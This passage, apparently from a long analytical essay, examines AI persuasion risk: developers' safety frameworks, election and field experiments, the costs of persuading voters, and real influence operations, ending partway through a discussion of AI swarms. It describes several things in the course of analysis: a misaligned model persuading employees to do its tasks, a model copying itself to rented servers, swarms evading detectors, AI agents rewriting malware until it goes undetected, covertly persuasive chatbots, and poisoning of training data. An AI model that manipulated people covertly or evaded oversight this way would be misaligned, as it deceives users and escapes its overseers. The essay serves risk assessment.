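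A safety researcher outside OpenAI, who asked to remain anonymous, gave the best defence in the *Fortune* report. He said that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and less clear-cut than a risk such as help with a biological weapon, so it seemed reasonable to deal with malicious uses through the terms of service. Persuasion is indeed hard to evaluate, since a test needs new participants for each model, and OpenAI gave more frequent releases as a reason to favour automated tests.

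The difficulty of testing is a reason to rely less on test results, but not a reason to believe the capability is low. Terms of service also work only where the company can see what users do, so they offer no protection once people can download a model and run it themselves.

Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's other measures had an effect. It had trained deep research to refuse some requests for political persuasion. Later, in the experiment by Costello and colleagues, GPT-5.2 mostly declined to promote conspiracy theories, unlike its rivals. OpenAI may therefore have reduced how often its models try to mislead people, though it no longer publishes a measure of how well they could.

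#### What dropping the category leaves out

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) compares the new version of the framework with 24 categories of AI risk compiled at MIT, and finds that the framework gives low priority to evaluating 21 of them. A company has to concentrate on some risks, but a narrow list becomes a problem when someone treats good results on the listed risks as evidence about the rest.

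In its 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that its models' own limitations had so far given it confidence that they were safe to release "in the areas tracked under the Preparedness Framework". This argument from inability was explicitly limited to the tracked areas. OpenAI removed persuasion from those areas in the same document, so the argument no longer covered persuasion.

Under the framework, OpenAI may also argue that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm because it cannot carry out tasks autonomously. Such a model could still persuade an employee to do the tasks for it. OpenAI mentions social engineering under long-range autonomy, one of its research categories, but only as a skill that a model might need during a long series of actions. A model that persuades well but plans badly would get no separate rating for persuasion.

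### Google's manipulation level

By contrast, Google added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, alongside CBRN, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. For each domain, Google defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose severe risk without safeguards, and sets lower alert thresholds to identify when a model may soon reach one.

Google defines the manipulation level as the ability to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. It calls the level exploratory because research is at an early stage, and it kept that label when it revised the framework in April 2026. Google kept the category, which OpenAI dropped, and treated weak measurement as a reason to mark the rating as provisional.

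Gemini 3 Pro reached none of the critical levels, but the results varied by domain:

| Domain | Main result for Gemini 3 Pro | Alert threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Solved 11 of 12 hard exercises, but none of 13 full attacks from start to finish | Reached |
| CBRN | Gave accurate information, generally without enough new or complete detail to help an attacker much | Not reached |
| Harmful manipulation | Influenced people more than a set of flashcards did on most measures, but not significantly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not reached |
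| Machine-learning research | Did better than earlier models, but well below the threshold | Not reached |

Gemini 3 Pro's ratings are the reverse of OpenAI's ratings of GPT-4o, since it triggered the warning in a technical domain but not in persuasion. Someone who knew only that Gemini 3 Pro had stayed below the manipulation threshold would have underestimated its hacking ability, so a low persuasion result can mislead just as a failed technical test can.

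The change between model generations is more informative than the thresholds. Gemini 3 Pro solved nearly twice as many of the 12 hard cyber exercises as Gemini 2.5 models, which solved 6. On manipulation, Google found no statistically significant difference between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro in their effect on people, although the newer model used manipulative tactics more often. The two kinds of skill seem to have improved at different rates, as OpenAI expected in 2023.

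The manipulation experiment was too small to rule out a useful improvement. Google reports that 421 people were in the condition where a model tried to manipulate them. Even if that many people had talked to each model, the difference between models would have had to be at least about 10 percentage points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it, assuming an outcome that happens around half the time.

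Google also counts success differently in the two domains. It gave the model 10 to 200 attempts at each hacking exercise and counted the exercise as solved if any attempt succeeded. In the manipulation experiment, it compared how often groups of people changed their views or acted on them. Under the hacking standard, the model would pass if it manipulated one person. That lenient standard suits hacking because an attacker can keep trying until something works. A scammer can do the same by sending one false investment offer to thousands of people.

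A change in the scale can also lower a rating without any change in ability. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, reached Google's alert threshold for CBRN. Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better on a set of biology benchmarks but did not reach the threshold, because Google had recalibrated the threshold to reflect expected real-world harm more closely. The new threshold may well be better, but a reader who compared the two models by their ratings would wrongly conclude that the newer one knew less about biology.

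### Other developers and the European code

When OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, Mowshowitz noted that other companies' comparable frameworks had never included it. In its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous, but left them out of its commitments because the capability was not yet well enough understood. Meta's February 2025 framework covered cyber attacks and chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI based its five criteria partly on Meta's, and Mowshowitz says the requirement that harm be immediate or irremediable also came from Meta.

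The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires companies that accept it to assess four risks: harmful manipulation, CBRN, cyber attack and loss of control. Accepting the Code is voluntary and is a way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. In April 2025, according to Goldman and Kahn, some members of the European Parliament had complained that the latest draft made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy optional.

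OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code. xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the list of risks, and Meta refused to sign. OpenAI has therefore agreed to assess, for European regulators, a risk that its own framework omits. The Code lets companies use different experiments, so their results could be very hard to compare.

### After the technical thresholds

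Leading models no longer fail many of the technical tests. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* reports that in April 2025 the company's safety advisers concluded that both models were below the high level in all three tracked categories. By March 2026 OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 Thinking, its first general-purpose model with safeguards for high capability in cybersecurity (*GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, 2026). Its Instant models had stayed below the high threshold until GPT-5.5 Instant, which the company treated as high in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, according to the *GPT-5.5 Instant* card.

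On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model has critical capability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its stricter security rules, and began monitoring for dangerous actions whenever the model was used as an agent.

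OpenAI's cyber rating rose from low, for GPT-4.5, to possibly critical in less than 18 months. Its definitions changed little over that time, judging by Mowshowitz's view that the 2025 cyber thresholds were essentially the same as the old ones. OpenAI published no persuasion rating after February 2025, so its ratings cannot show how persuasion has changed relative to cyber.

A developer can no longer argue that these models are safe because they fail cyber or biology tests. It can still argue that a model cannot do particular tasks, such as the 13 full attacks that Gemini 3 Pro could not complete. Otherwise, it has to show that its safeguards work. OpenAI requires safeguards against the specific harms in its tracked categories, so a safety case based on them can fail to cover persuasion, just as one based on inability can. For example, a filter that stops a model from writing malicious code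 does not stop it from winning someone's trust in conversation.

The original argument still holds for weaker models, which are also the ones developers test least. OpenAI's 2025 framework ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for a smaller model derived from one that was below the high level, unless the company has reason to suspect a significant increase in capability. Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. Four months later, GPT-4.1 was one of the chatbots that Chen and colleagues found more persuasive than campaign advertisements.

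## Studies of AI persuasion in everyday use and elections

GPT-4.1 and its rivals persuaded people who had agreed to take part in a study, whereas a voter can delete an unsolicited text message from a campaign. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most research on AI persuasion measures attitude change under "enforced exposure". Such research can't show how much influence a persuasive model has when people are free to ignore it.

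Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, divide persuasion into two steps, following the political scientist John Zaller. People have to receive a message before they can accept or reject it. The average effect on a population is therefore

average effect = share of people who receive the message × average effect on those people

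An experiment with paid volunteers measures the second factor and sets the first to 1.

### Conversations before three elections

In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin and colleagues ran the same persuasion experiment during national election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to AIhub, they randomly assigned people to a text conversation with a chatbot that promoted one side or the other, and measured the change in their opinions and voting intentions.

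More than 2,000 people took part in the American experiment, in which the chatbot favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Someone who moves from 10 to 14 on that scale probably still votes for Trump, so the result does not mean that 3.9% of them changed sides. PsyPost reports that about a third of the initial shift remained when the researchers contacted people again weeks later. In Canada and Poland the shifts were as large as ten points, according to NoypiGeeks, perhaps because fewer voters there had made up their minds.

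According to PsyPost, the American effect is considerably larger than video advertisements typically achieve, and Tadepalli puts the effects across the three countries at several times those of typical political ads. Chen and colleagues (2025) compared chatbots and videos within the same experiment and found no such advantage. In their first experiment, with 5,198 people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued that undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower fees that state colleges charge local residents. Support rose by about 13 percentage points immediately and was still about 5 points higher a month later. A three-minute video of a teacher making the same case was equally persuasive. The second experiment compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with real campaign advertisements on three issues, and the chatbot was again no more persuasive.

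So it is unclear whether the chatbots of early 2025 were more persuasive than advertisements, but the newer models that Chen and colleagues tested in their 2026 experiments were. In all of these studies, however, the researchers had already recruited the audience.

### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

In a field experiment that appeared in November 2026, Kalla randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups. The first had a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks and could use it for whatever they liked. Whenever a certain economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot argued against the user's existing view of it without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. The second group had an unmodified chatbot. The third had an unmodified chatbot, followed by a single openly persuasive conversation.

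Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

The covert effect may be zero. If the three groups were about the same size, the standard error of the difference between two of them would be roughly 0.04 standard deviations before adjusting for people's starting views. The true effect could then plausibly be as high as 0.12 standard deviations, only a third of the effect of the open conversation.

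The open conversation moved Kalla's participants about as much as chatbots move people in survey experiments, so they were not unusually hard to persuade. The covert effect was probably smaller because they received less persuasion. It was about 9% of the open effect (0.034 compared with 0.36), which is what one would expect if 9% of people had received the equivalent of one open conversation and everyone else had received nothing. People who use a chatbot to write emails or plan meals may go weeks without mentioning economic policy.

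This makes Kalla's result compatible with Lin and colleagues'. Lin's participants talked about the candidates for six minutes because that was their task. Kalla's covert chatbot could try to persuade users only when its subject came up, and they might then have wanted only a quick answer. Some of its early effects may also have faded by the end of the eight weeks, whereas the open conversation took place after that.

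Other experiments make it unlikely that the explanation is people responding better to an AI that is open about its aims. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Warning them that it would try to persuade them made the conversation an estimated 1.8 points less effective, a difference that could be due to chance. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested a more explicit warning, a card that showed people the chatbot's exact instructions before they talked to it. The card reduced persuasion on 60 British policy positions on which AI had been especially persuasive in an earlier study. If openness had any effect in Kalla's experiment, it probably made the single conversation less persuasive.

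Kalla's experiment also leaves out the influence of ordinary chatbots. His comparison group used one, so the 0.034 is only what covert argument added to any such influence. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes a study in which popular chatbots' summaries of historical events shifted people's opinions, although nobody had told the chatbots to persuade.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. This is a good reason to doubt that a covertly partisan chatbot would change many votes through occasional remarks. But the open conversation shows that the chatbot could persuade people who listened to it.

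### What it costs to persuade a voter

A campaign can pay to get people to listen. Chen and colleagues' 2025 study estimates the price by dividing the cost of reaching one person by the lasting effect on that person:

cost per persuaded voter = cost per person reached / change in the probability of support

They tried three ways of finding people to talk to a chatbot: advertising on Meta's platforms, advertising there with an offer of $1 for a conversation, and using Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. They compared these with YouTube advertisements that viewers cannot skip.

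| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, unpaid, through Meta | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, $1 payment, through Meta | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

Chatbots look cheaper mainly because of the effects the researchers assumed. They asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey would carry over to the real world. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The researchers used 1%, arguing that campaigns often have minimal effects and that experts overestimate persuasion. For chatbots, they assumed the whole effect would carry over.

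Using the experts' median, an advertisement would have a lasting effect of 0.7 percentage points and cost about $7 per persuaded voter. Advertisements are cheaper than even the Prolific chatbot if slightly more than 2% of their survey effect lasts. The researchers acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbots' effect, since participants recruited through Prolific were more willing to engage than those recruited through Meta. The estimate of $48 to $74 against $100 is therefore weak evidence that AI persuasion is cheaper.

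Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement that offered payment, 73 (fewer than 1%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. If the same advertisement reached 130 million American adults, it would produce an estimated 57,000 votes, or 4.4 per 10,000 viewers. The YouTube campaign would produce an estimated 21,000 votes from 42 million viewers, or 5 per 10,000. On these assumptions, a conversation is 100 times as persuasive as an advertisement, but so few people have one that the two campaigns produce similar numbers of votes per viewer.

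A more persuasive model would lower the cost per vote only in proportion to the added effect of each conversation. Doubling that effect would halve the cost, but 99 out of 100 people would still ignore the invitation.

### Chatbots in the 2026 American campaigns

During the 2026 midterm elections, campaigns tried out AI on voters who had not volunteered to take part. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes chatbots that text voters using campaign-approved material. The chatbots can hold thousands of conversations a day, asking voters what they care about and sometimes trying to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used them despite being "personally pretty against AI".

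Few voters replied. Tadepalli, citing CBS News, reports that one campaign got a response from 1.7% of the people it targeted. In a Wisconsin court race, a group supporting Chris Taylor told Wisconsin Public Radio that its chatbot had texted more than 1.1 million people and that over 10,000 had responded, or about 0.9%. Some of them presumably replied only to complain, but even if every reply had led to a conversation with the lasting 5-point effect that Chen and colleagues assumed, the result would have been about 500 extra votes.

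A partner at Vector Political, a company that sells AI texting, gave a higher figure in WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*. He said that 5–10% of people respond, and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts. His company had sent 2.5 million messages and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. That is about one conversation per hundred messages, though the rate per person could be higher because one person may have received several messages.

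Campaigns spent far more on advertisements made with AI, at least $187 million according to Tadepalli, who adds that the campaigns admitted these ads were not very effective. Most other uses did not involve talking to voters. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reports that Republican strategists used AI to simulate voters' reactions to events and to scan social media, while AI agents that would try to persuade voters by phone were still "on the horizon" in April. AAPC's *2026 Member Survey* (2026) found that most of the American political consultants it covered still used AI for internal tasks. The midterms were therefore a fairly limited test of the AI conversations that work so well in experiments.

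### Attention as the bottleneck

Tadepalli argues that the experiments test persuasion under the easiest conditions. Participants have volunteered their attention for a long conversation, and their willingness to do so suggests that they don't hold their beliefs very strongly. The AI can write full paragraphs, and people trust it by default. A canvasser, by contrast, has to get a voter's attention before the voter shuts the door. AI did better than canvassers when Hackenburg and colleagues had both raise money for charity, but that advantage only helps once a conversation has started.

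Simon (2026) similarly argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that being persuasive is the easy part. He accepts that AI persuasion works and has become very cheap in principle, but says that getting someone's attention is difficult and changing a view they already hold is harder still. He expects these obstacles to limit good uses of persuasive AI, such as helping people quit smoking, as well as bad ones.

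The response rates and Kalla's experiment both support this argument well. Kalla's participants were already using the chatbot and paying attention to it, but they weren't thinking about the policy. A persuader needs people to pay attention to a particular subject long enough to hear an argument, and a popular product does not guarantee that.

#### Votes and polls

Tadepalli finds the election result the most compelling evidence. If AI messages had changed many minds, he reasons, the side that used them most should have gained support late in the campaign, and the polls would have missed some of that gain. Republicans accounted for about 90% of spending on AI-generated advertisements, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

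This is weak evidence that AI persuasion had no effect. Polls can be wrong for many other reasons, such as which voters agree to answer them, and they would already have reflected any persuasion by AI early in the campaign. A party that expects to lose may also spend more on new methods, which would make those methods look ineffective.

A realistic effect would also be too small to detect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that chatbots hold a proper conversation with 2% of voters and permanently raise a party's support among them by 5 percentage points. The party would gain 0.1 points overall, far less than a polling error of 4 points.

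In addition, most of the AI spending that Tadepalli counts went on advertisements, which don't let viewers argue back. They differ from other advertisements mainly in how the campaign made them. The texting campaigns were closer to the experiments, and both examples named above, Parsi's and the one for Taylor, were on the Democratic side. By Tadepalli's reasoning, the Democrats' better-than-expected result could be evidence that those chatbots worked. That is hard to believe when the chatbots got so few replies, and it shows that a polling error can reveal little about its cause. The result does make it unlikely that AI gave Republicans a very large advantage.

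#### People who ask for an argument

Campaigns don't have to attract everyone's attention before an AI can reach them. Users of r/ChangeMyView had asked for arguments against their opinions, and the covert AI comments did well there even though people could have ignored them.

Voters who consult a chatbot about an election are in a similar position. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (Caucus AI, 2026) reports a May 2026 survey of 1,892 people in which 15% said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 68% for news articles. That 15% is about nine times the share of voters who answered the campaign's chatbot. People who consult one about an election also raise the subject themselves. Kalla's average over everyone who used his covert chatbot is weak evidence of how a biased chatbot could affect them.

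The company that runs a popular chatbot could also gain from a very small average effect. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that 121 million people used the leading chatbots every day in March 2025. If covert argument changed the minds of 1% of them, it would persuade about 1.2 million people at almost no extra cost. However, those people would be spread across many countries, and the true effect may be zero.

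#### Aims other than political opinion

A low average matters less to someone who needs to persuade only a few people. According to Tadepalli, 10–20% of the voters who answered the campaign's chatbot stayed engaged for an hour or more. If a fraudster texted 100,000 people and got the same rates, 1,700 would reply, and between 170 and 340 would keep talking for at least an hour. That would be too few for a campaign that needs to move a whole state, but it could be very profitable for the fraudster. The rates might not carry over, since people may be warier of a stranger offering an investment than of a candidate.

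A persuader might also want to change what people do, not just their political opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) cites evidence from other fields that effects on attitudes and behaviour don't always match. In its two studies of 14,779 British adults, AI models had sizeable effects when they tried to persuade people to act for a cause, for example by signing a real petition with their name and email address. Those people had agreed to the conversation, so the result doesn't answer the objection about attention. But it does mean we can't tell from Kalla's small effect on an attitude how a covert chatbot would affect what people do.

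Sometimes an AI model already has a person's attention, as when it works with the same employee every day. The analysts who followed Claude Code's suggestions on method were trying to finish a report and had not set aside time to hear a persuasive message. Tadepalli limits his claim to direct persuasion in politics and on social media, and says it does not cover an AI that controls a platform's recommendations.

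### Skill without an audience

A very persuasive model may still have little influence if few people pay attention to it. This weakens the worry that any fluent model could cause a catastrophe just by talking, but it doesn't mean that a model that fails technical tests cannot persuade people. The limit comes from the model's audience rather than its abilities, and a developer can give it millions of listeners overnight by putting it into a popular app, without changing the model.

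A developer whose safety case relied on the model lacking an audience would have to show who will talk to the model, for how long and about what, and that none of this will change dangerously while the model is in use. The developer could perhaps show this for a model that runs inside one company's software, but doesn't know who will talk to a model that anyone can download.

In the two-threshold model, the level at which persuasion becomes dangerous depends on the audience, so two models with the same score on a hacking test could differ in whether they reach it. A chatbot that has to win over strangers by text message might never reach it, even with the skill of a champion debater, while an agent that gives advice all day to someone who trusts it might reach it with ordinary skill.

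## Whether influence at scale needs technical skill as well as persuasive text

A chatbot must reach strangers before it can persuade them. If it has to reach them without help, its technical skill limits its influence.

### The steps of a campaign

Suppose someone wants to turn a town against a planned wind farm by talking to its residents online. They have to choose whom to approach, get accounts on the sites those people use, and stop the sites from removing them. They also have to hold thousands of conversations, remember what each resident said, and keep the accounts from contradicting each other. Finally, they have to get the residents who agree to do something, such as send an objection to the council.

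| Step | Model working alone | Model with a human operator | Chatbot that people already consult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Has to research people and pick some | The operator picks | Users come to it |
| Getting a channel | Has to open accounts, pass identity checks and pay for services | The operator supplies accounts | Comes with the product |
| Avoiding removal | Has to hide signs of automation and replace lost accounts | The operator replaces accounts | Only the company running it is likely to remove it |
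| Holding many conversations | Has to find computing power and run many copies | The operator provides the computers | The company's servers do this |
| Remembering each one | Has to keep and search its own records | The operator sets up ordinary software | Comes with products that store past chats |
| Coordinating | Has to divide the work and keep stories consistent | The operator makes the plan | Necessary only for plans that involve several users |
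| Turning agreement into action | Has to give people a way to act and check that they did | The operator sets up the petition or payment | Comes free if users can act by themselves |

Persuasion experiments test little in this table beyond what happens inside a conversation. Even the donation experiment, which measured behaviour, gave participants both the money and an easy way to donate it.

A rough formula for a campaign run through accounts shows why the other steps matter:

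people persuaded = accounts × days each account lasts × conversations per account per day × share of people persuaded

In an invented example, 100 accounts that each last 10 days, hold 20 conversations a day and persuade 5% of people would persuade 1,000 people. A model that could open only two such accounts would persuade 20. Better arguments could not make up the difference, because two accounts would hold only 400 conversations. A public chatbot doesn't need to open any accounts. If it has a million users and 1% of them bring up the wind farm, it would persuade 500 people at the same 5% rate.

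How much technical skill a step takes also depends on how good the defences against it are. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, examine the risks in Mali, Ethiopia and other African countries. They note that language models perform worse in many African languages because there is less data, which makes automated campaigns clumsier, but that the lack of data also weakens automated moderation and fact-checking. A model that platforms would quickly catch in English might therefore go undetected for longer in a language their detectors handle badly.

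### A model working alone from outside

To influence people, a model that has no users, such as an agent that has copied itself to a rented server, has to do everything in the table's second column. Autonomy tests measure most of that work. GPT-4o, which OpenAI rated medium for persuasion, failed all of OpenAI's trials of this kind. It could write a good argument against the wind farm but almost certainly could not have run the campaign.

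METR concluded that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could not survive on the internet without human support. A model that can't keep itself running also can't keep up a campaign for weeks without that support, so the conclusion rules out some of the persuasion that METR did not examine.

However, autonomy tests can make such a campaign look harder than it is, because a campaign can survive many failures, while one mistake may end a long cyber attack. A model that succeeds in opening an account only 20% of the time needs five attempts per account on average, which hardly matters if each attempt takes little time or money. That rate falls well short of METR's standard of succeeding half the time, so Google's standard of one success in many attempts fits better here. The inability argument works for a model that almost never manages a necessary step, but it is much weaker for one that usually fails but sometimes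 succeeds.

A persuasive model might talk someone into doing the technical work for it, just as the bedridden robber in Clymer and colleagues' example might talk a guard into fetching the diamond. But the robber can already speak to the guard, while a model that can't open an account or send a message has nobody to recruit. Once the model has even one regular listener, that person could open more accounts for it, so failed autonomy tests no longer rule out an influence campaign.

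### A model already talking to its users

For a public chatbot, the company has already done most of the work listed in the table. Even coordination is partly unnecessary, because every copy of the model has the same parameters. If training has biased the model on some subject, the bias can appear in every conversation about it without the copies communicating.

Weak planning still limits what a chatbot can do. To get one user to open a bank account and another to pay money into it, the model would have to keep track of several people over days or weeks and react when one of them backed out. Failing autonomy tests is good evidence that it can't do this, but very little evidence about whether it can shift many users' opinions slightly or talk one person into something harmful in a single conversation. The size of such effects is a separate question, and in Kalla's field experiment a covertly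 persuasive chatbot had almost no effect.

Some influence operations already try to reach people through chatbots. Johnson (2026), in *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot*, reports on a network of fake local news sites across 14 American states that researchers believe is meant to make chatbots favour particular candidates. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which seems to have a similar purpose. It repeats articles across hundreds of web domains that are unpleasant to use and have few human visitors, so the articles are probably intended for the software that collects text for language models.

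The method can at least influence the model. Schroeder and colleagues cite research by Waight and others, who found Chinese state-coordinated media in the text that developers use for training. Further training on that material made open models more favourable towards China's institutions and leaders.

In these cases the chatbot doesn't need an aim or any skill as an agent, since it only has to answer a user's question by repeating what it has read. A small model that fails every technical test can do that. The user may not believe the answer, though, and a planted story also has to compete with everything else the model has read.

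### Operators who supply the missing steps

Most known influence operations that use AI have people running them. OpenAI reports on those it finds among its own users and often rates them on the Brookings Institution's Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. The scale measures how far a campaign spreads beyond the accounts that its operators control:

- a campaign scores 1 if it stays on one platform and attracts no real audience;
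- it scores 2 if it is active on several platforms but still attracts no real audience;
- it scores 3 if it is active on several platforms and real communities begin to pick it up;
- scores of 4 and 5 are for campaigns that break through to the mainstream, for example through news outlets or well-known people;
- a score of 6 is for campaigns that lead to a policy response or a call for violence.

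| Operation and origin | Reported | Score | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel | May 2024 | 2 or lower | No substantial audience |
| Stop News, Russia | October 2024 | 3 | Apparent partnerships with other organisations |
| Nine-emdash Line, China | October 2025 | 2 | Replies often came only from its own accounts |
| Tech and Tariffs, China | June 2026 | 1 | Little or no engagement with most posts |
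| International Burke Institute, Russia | August 2026 | Low 3 | Telegram channels with 10,000–20,000 followers each |
| Bogus Bylines, Iran | October 2026 | 4 | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets |
| Dark Clark, Russia | October 2026 | 5 | Fact-checks and official denials |

The pattern of low scores began with OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024). All five operations in the report used AI to write more text with fewer language errors, and some also used it to reply to their own posts to make the posts look popular. None attracted many real readers. Ben Nimmo, who investigated the operations for OpenAI, told Michigan Public (2024) that AI does not solve the main problem, which is getting content in front of people in a believable way.

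Language models improved greatly over the next two years, yet the Tech and Tariffs campaign of June 2026 had the lowest score in the table. If poor writing had held these operations back, better models should have helped this campaign. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the sample is small and the operators differ in skill, but the successful campaigns also suggest that poor writing wasn't the obstacle.

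#### Front organisations and invented journalists

The Russian operation that OpenAI calls Dark Clark ran a research organisation in Latin America, the Social Research Center, with an invented leader named Mia Clark. It hired local people who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that much of the centre's published work was these employees' own research. *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to an unknown superior, and that in most cases OpenAI did not see them using it for campaign content.

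Some of the material that spread was fabricated evidence. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, the group released a fake recording of a water company employee claiming that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied the claim (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*). Such a recording can do damage even if its maker has no skill at conversation.

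The Iranian operation invented at least seven journalists and pitched their articles to real outlets, mostly small or medium-sized. This worked because an editor who accepts an article also supplies the readers. The operation scored 4 on the Breakout Scale, but many of the articles drew few comments or reactions. The scale measures how far a message travels, not how many people believe it. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) similarly writes that AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that their effect on public opinion remains in question.

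OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an operation that also relied on a false front, the Burke Institute, a supposed think tank that claimed experts such as Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky on its website. OpenAI checked 36 of the site's articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. ChatGPT wrote posts promoting the site, a job that a much weaker model could have done.

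In these operations, people chose the targets, recruited the staff and built the institutions. A model's failure on autonomy tests would have made little difference, because nobody was asking the model to work autonomously.

#### Operations that hand more of the work to AI

This can change with stronger models, as Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) shows. The report covers activity between December 2025 and August 2026, and describes a Russian espionage group that automated much of its phishing (sending messages that trick people into giving up access). The group's AI workflows researched and registered web domains, set up the servers, sent the emails and watched for victims who fell for them. When security software detected the group's malicious programs, AI agents rewrote them until they went undetected. The human operator mainly stepped in to refine the instructions.

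Phishing depends on persuading someone to believe the email. In this operation, AI also did much of the work of getting a channel and avoiding detection, work that people did for Dark Clark. The group used technically skilled models, so the case is not evidence that technically weaker models could do the same.

WDBO, an American radio station, says that in the same report Anthropic described nine influence operations, some of which created hundreds of accounts that looked like ordinary people's and promoted the same political view. DiResta says Iranian state propagandists also used Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns and to plan the Supreme Leader's funeral.

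Threat reports probably give a distorted picture of how operators use AI. Companies can describe only the operations they catch, and they see only the part of each operation that uses their own products. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) links an operation that Anthropic had exposed to one that OpenAI had disrupted earlier, so banned operators may move to another provider. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer would not appear in either company's records. The reports are good evidence that people use AI as one tool among several, but they don't reliably show how common other arrangements are.

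### AI swarms

In January 2026 *Science* published the article by Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, whose 22 authors include specialists in misinformation, computer science and psychology. They warn of "malicious AI swarms", groups of AI agents that run an influence campaign together. By their definition, the agents in a swarm keep lasting identities and memories, work towards shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions as they happen, need little human supervision, and can work across several platforms.

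Schroeder and colleagues contrast AI swarms with Russia's Twitter campaign before the 2016 American election, in which people ran the fake accounts. Just 1% of users saw 70% of the campaign's content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI could remove the limits of cost and speed on campaigns run by people. A swarm could map a social network to find receptive communities, test huge numbers of message variants, and stay active around the clock. Because its accounts would post different things at different times, it might also escape detectors that look for copied text and synchronised posting.

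The Russian example can also support the opposite conclusion. If the campaign failed because so few people saw most of it, more posts would have helped only if they reached other people. The article's answer is that swarms could get into communities and gain followers there, but its evidence comes largely from experiments and simulations.

Their most distinctive claim is that hundreds of apparently independent accounts could create a false consensus, making a rare opinion look popular. People judge what is normal partly by what others around them seem to think. Suppose 30 accounts that appear to belong to neighbours each post a passing complaint about a local wind farm. None of the posts contains an argument, and a persuasion experiment on any one of them would find almost no effect, but together they could change what a resident believes the town thinks.

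This kind of influence depends more on coordination than on persuasive text. One of the five properties is varied, lifelike writing, but most of the others are abilities of agents, so failing autonomy tests is evidence that a model could not run a swarm unaided. Experiments in which one model talks to one person would not detect the danger of a coordinated swarm.

Coordination itself may not need much skill. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025) simulated a social network in which AI agents ran an influence operation without human help. Agents given minimal information about their teammates coordinated nearly as strongly as agents that could discuss strategy together. But every agent in a simulation starts with a working account, which is one of the hardest things to get and keep on a real platform.

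#### How far real campaigns have come

The article presents its harms as conditional, and two of its authors have since helped to set out how far reality falls short of them. Their October 2026 paper on Africa finds no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. It arranges AI campaigns in four levels:

1. people use AI to write, translate or vary their messages;
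2. people direct a set of accounts with distinct invented identities;
3. agents change their messages and targets in response to reactions, with less supervision;
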